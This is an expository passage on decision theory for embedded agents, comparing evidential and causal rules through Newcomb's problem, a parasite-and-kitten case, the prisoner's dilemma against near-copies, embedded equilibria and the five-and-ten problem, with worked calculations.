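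In Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in philosophy, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects $990,000 from the closed box alone and $11,000 from both, so it takes only the closed box. A causal agent that thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty expects $500,000 from the closed box alone and $501,000 from both, so it takes both.

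In the second test, half the population carries a parasite that lowers its host's utility by 10, and petting a kitten adds 1. Carriers pet the kitten 80% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. An evidential agent puts its probability of infection at 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it refrains. Its expected utility is therefore −7 for petting and −2 for refraining, so it refrains. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 whatever it does, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for refraining, so it pets the kitten.

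Everitt and colleagues extend both problems to two steps and calculate what each agent does.

| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one | takes one |
| With a contract on offer | signs, takes one | refuses, takes one | refuses, takes one |
| With a chance to look first | doesn't care, takes both | won't look, takes one | won't look, takes one |
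| Kitten | pets | doesn't pet | doesn't pet |
| Kitten, with a doctor | sees doctor, pets | sees doctor, doesn't pet | skips doctor, doesn't pet |

The contract costs $300,000 and fines the agent for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. The evidential agents have a different weakness. They turn down free information, because if they looked into the closed box, they would take both boxes whatever they saw. The action-evidential agent therefore expects only $501,000 if it looks. The policy-evidential agent expects only $11,000, because it counts its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the closed one is empty.

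The doctor example is meant to show the two evidential rules choosing differently. The cure lowers utility by 4. Without it, healthy agents always meet a kitten, while four in five infected agents fall ill before they meet one. The policy-evidential agent already treats its plan not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and skips. The action-evidential agent values skipping at −4.3 and takes the cure. But the calculation assumes that agents who are already ill make a second, pointless choice, which matches the plan only half the time. Without that choice, the policy-evidential value of skipping drops to −5.1 and both agents see the doctor.

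The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents do choose differently in a cleaner case. Suppose every infected agent falls ill tonight and loses 10, and every agent meets a kitten tomorrow. By then each agent will know whether it was infected, so it has no reason not to pet the kitten. A cure today costs 6. The action-evidential agent puts the chance of infection at 0.5, so it expects to lose 5 without the cure and doesn't buy it. The policy-evidential agent already treats tomorrow's petting as evidence of infection and puts the chance at 0.8, so it expects to lose 8 without the cure and buys it.

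### Playing against a near-copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose an agent plays against a near-copy of itself, which makes the same move with probability p. If the agent conditions on its move, it calculates

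- cooperate: 3p + 0 · (1 − p) = 3p,
- defect: 1 · p + 5 · (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 7p > 5, which means p must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4.

An agent that intervenes assigns a fixed probability q to the copy cooperating, regardless of its own choice. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, and p does not enter the calculation. Two perfect copies that reason this way get 1 each, whereas they would get 3 each if they conditioned on their own choices.

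Meulemans and colleagues show that conditioning agents don't have to know in advance that they are copies. Take two identical agents that care only about the current round, and suppose that each gives a probability of 0.1 to the other being its copy. If the other player isn't a copy, each agent thinks it has a 2% chance of always defecting. The remaining 98% is spread over players that defect for a while and then cooperate for good: half of them start cooperating in round 1, a quarter in round 2, and so on. (Every other pattern gets a tiny probability.)

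Both agents defect at first. Each matching move is evidence that the other player is a copy, because an independent player would probably make a different move before long. After three rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy rises to 0.44. Cooperating is then worth 2.04 and defecting 1.97, so both agents switch to cooperating, and each further match strengthens their belief that they are playing a copy. If they had started with a probability below about 1%, they would have defected forever.

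### Does simplicity favour copies?

The outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring simple hypotheses is suitable, because two copies of a program take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated programs. They note that agents may be similar for ordinary reasons, either because they share an origin, as when two AI systems start from the same base model, or because they arrived separately at the same solution to a problem.

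They measure similarity as

S = log( w(policy and environment together) / ( w(policy) · w(environment) ) ),

where w is the prior weight and the environment includes the other agents. If S is positive, a predictor that keeps a joint prior has an error bound that is lower by exactly S than one that keeps separate priors. In universes where S is negative, its bound is higher. Averaged over the joint prior, it never predicts worse.

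Meulemans and colleagues prove that S can be arbitrarily large under any Solomonoff prior by building pairs of policy and environment around a shared component. A second theorem extends the result to other programs with a shared part that we can identify from their behaviour. These results make it reasonable for an agent to take copies seriously from the start. They don't establish how many of the agents it will meet are copies, or whether a particular one will match its move more than 5/7 of the time. Even agents that share most of their code may differ in the part that decides whether to cooperate.

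### Embedded equilibria

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player would gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives to the Nash equilibrium for agents that treat their own choices as evidence.

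In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own conditional beliefs, which correctly predict everything that happens but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also know one another's policies and agree on what would follow if one of them deviated. If they agree that "if I defected, my copy would defect too", mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

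The convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all moves and knows its own payoffs. Each agent must plan perfectly using its conditional beliefs. Its mixture must have a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and must give every possible history a positive probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. The agents' play then comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. A further theorem shows that if all the agents have the same mixture, their play comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

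None of this guarantees cooperation, since the agents that defect forever are in equilibrium too. In more general environments, where agents can't see everything and don't know the rewards in advance, the guarantee of equilibrium rules out very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

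Cooperation doesn't always need evidential reasoning. In the general setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can include the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It may then cooperate because it believes its move causes the other player's. This belief is false if the other player is a separate agent, but as long as two such agents keep making the same moves, nothing they see contradicts it.

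### When conditioning and intervening agree

The two sides may be closer than they look. Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal and action-evidential rules differ only in what the agent believes about the hidden state. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h) · P(a | s, h) / P(a | h).

Suppose the agent's action depends only on the history and a private coin toss, and its self-model is correct about this. Then P(a | s, h) equals P(a | h) for every s, so the fraction P(a | s, h) / P(a | h) is 1. Considering the action therefore doesn't change the agent's belief about s, as the causal rule requires. The same factors cancel for past actions, so Ortega and colleagues would get the same answer.

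An embedded agent doesn't have to know its own policy to behave exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it does so if its prior beliefs about its policy are independent of those about its environment. The two behave differently when the embedded agent is uncertain about its policy and this uncertainty is tied to its uncertainty about the environment.

Copies seem to be an obvious exception, but they need closer inspection. Suppose two copies know that their shared program cooperates with probability 0.9, and each tosses its own coin. If one of them considers defecting, it learns nothing about the other's coin, and the copy still cooperates with probability 0.9. Conditioning now gives 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting, and so it favours defection just as intervening does. (An agent that acts on this will defect, so its self-model can't stay correct.)

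If the copies use the same coin, their moves always match and conditioning favours cooperation, but then the randomness isn't private. So even with an exact copy, the two rules give different results only if the agent is unsure what their common program will do, or if something besides the visible history drives both choices.

### Testing this on the imitator

The imitator choosing between the prize and the frog looks like a counterexample. It chooses each box half the time, and its model predicts these choices as well as possible by giving each box probability 1/2, but conditioning on its choice makes it certain of a prize.

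The imitator's self-model predicts its choices correctly on average but is wrong about how they depend on the prize's location. The model learned from an informed expert, so it assigns P(box 1 | prize in box 1) = 1 and P(box 1 | prize in box 2) = 0. For the imitator, both probabilities are actually 1/2. With the right values, the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1, and conditioning on the choice of box 1 gives a probability of 1/2 that the prize is there, the same as intervening. A "correct self-model" must therefore predict the agent's actions correctly for every value of the hidden variable, not just on average.

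The example also violates the grain-of-truth condition, because the model has no hypothesis in which an uninformed player chooses. Suppose we add one with weight 0.01 and let the imitator play repeatedly, with new boxes each time. Before it opens the first box, it still assigns probability 0.995 to a prize. The first frog, which takes two games on average to appear, rules out the "informed" hypothesis, and from then on the imitator assigns probability 0.5 to a prize. An agent that conditions on its own choices can therefore recover from this delusion if it can survive the mistakes it makes first.

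This weakens one of the practical arguments for conditioning. Large predictive models do estimate conditional probabilities, but they learn most of them from text by other authors, so their self-models start with the same fault as the imitator's. Conditioning on their own actions is risky until training on their own behaviour corrects that fault.

### Actions the agent didn't intend

In some cases the hidden variable does influence the action, and the agent is then wrong to treat its action as an intervention. For example, Wyeth's robot has a computer that malfunctions in radioactive rooms. Suppose a room has a 10% chance of being radioactive, and the robot makes an erratic move 30% of the time in a radioactive room and 1% of the time elsewhere. Conditioning on an erratic move raises the probability of radiation to 0.77. Treating the move as an intervention leaves the probability at 0.1 and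 ignores a useful warning.

The robot can also stay out of such rooms if it foresees its own errors. Suppose the job is worth 10 when the robot behaves and −50 when it doesn't. If the robot expects to misbehave with probability 0.3, the expected value of entering drops from 10 to −8.

This second advantage comes from predicting future actions, so a separate self-model like Self-AIXI's could also provide it. A forum post, *World-models containing self-models*, gives an example without radiation. One action earns a fairly large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. A planner that only learns what each action does to the environment will learn the effects of doing nothing very well, but it will never learn that the rewarded action forces it to do nothing, because its model doesn't cover its own choices. In every episode, it plans as if it could still choose freely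 after taking that action.

The post suggests learning a second model that predicts the next state without being given the action, so that the model must also predict the agent's own behaviour. A reply points out that this is hard if the agent is complicated. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to 20 bits for a time t needs about a million times t in total, but a hypothesis that has to predict the agent can run for only t.

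Self-prediction doesn't deal with every fault. If a fault always swaps left and right, Wyeth's agent learns what happens after the robot goes left, wants that outcome, and selects "left", so the robot goes right. Wyeth and Hutter also designed a variant of AIXI that recalculates at every step which actions it had really chosen. This variant can treat the swap as a feature of the environment and select "right" to make the robot go left.

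### The causal theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists say that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. They argue that an agent's own choice shouldn't change its beliefs about things the choice doesn't affect. Many philosophers accept this even though it leaves causal agents poorer in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

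Everitt and colleagues judge the causal and evidential rules by the rewards agents collect when following them, and conclude that neither rule is the final answer. Causal agents get less reward in Newcomb's problem, while evidential agents get less in the kitten problem because they give up the pleasure of petting the kitten and are infected just as often as causal agents.

The correct self-model described above changes what an evidential agent does in the kitten problem, the usual example of a spurious correlation. The figures of 80% and 20% describe a population in which the parasite influences people's choices. If an agent decides by calculating expected rewards, and the parasite doesn't affect the calculation, it makes the same choice whether or not it is infected. An agent that knew this would keep the probability of infection at 0.5, calculate expected rewards of −4 for petting and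 −5 for refraining, and pet the kitten. The evidential agent in the example loses because its self-model describes other people. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch of this kind, since they assume both a deterministic policy and a model that gives every action a nonzero probability.

Newcomb's predictor is different if it has studied the agent's own way of deciding. The correlation then holds whichever rule the agent adopts, as it does with a copy that runs the same program. So the objection from spurious correlations doesn't refute conditioning, but it does show that the agent must distinguish correlations that will hold for its own decisions from those that hold only for the people in its data. The data may not be enough to tell them apart.

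### The five-and-ten problem

A harder objection concerns actions that the agent is almost sure it won't take. Researchers who study agents that reason about their own source code call it the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it proves that it will take the five. The statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is then true in formal logic, because its first half is false. The agent may treat this as a reason to take the five, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

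The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose the agent gives the following weights to three hypotheses:

- 0.9999: I always take the five, and both notes are genuine.
- 0.00008: I pick at random, and the ten is a forgery worth nothing.
- 0.00002: I pick at random, and both notes are genuine.

If the agent conditions on taking the ten, it rules out the first hypothesis, under which it never takes the ten. The other two remain at odds of four to one, so the ten has an expected value of 0.2 · $10 = $2. The agent takes the five, as the first hypothesis predicted. The other two hypotheses lose weight in every round, but the odds between them stay the same, so the ten is still worth $2 after a thousand rounds. An agent that treated its choice as an intervention would keep all the original weights, value the ten at $9.9992, and take it.

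These beliefs satisfy the grain of uncertainty because they give every action a positive probability. Including one universe where actions are random is enough. The condition prevents division by zero, but hypotheses with almost no weight can then determine the untried action's estimated value. Meulemans and colleagues recognise that conditioning can make such traps worse, because an agent may take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Wyeth raises but does not answer the related question of an agent that reads its own source code and becomes practically certain of its decisions.

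Cooperation between copies depends on the same kind of improbable hypothesis. Suppose two copies are almost sure that both will cooperate. If an agent assigns the remaining probability to universes in which both defect, it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it assigns that probability to universes in which only it defects, it expects a payoff of 5, so it defects. As long as both copies cooperate, they collect hardly any evidence about which assignment is right.

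Random exploration solves the five-and-ten problem. If the agent picks a note at random 1% of the time, and its main hypothesis includes this, then taking the ten is most likely explained by a random pick. The main hypothesis keeps 99% of the weight, and the agent values the ten at about $9.92. But the same randomness undermines cooperation with a copy. If both players intend to cooperate, are sure of this, and each independently defect by accident 1% of the time, an agent that considers defecting will attribute the defection to its own accident. It still expects the copy to cooperate, so it values defection at 4.96 and cooperation at 2.97, and defects.
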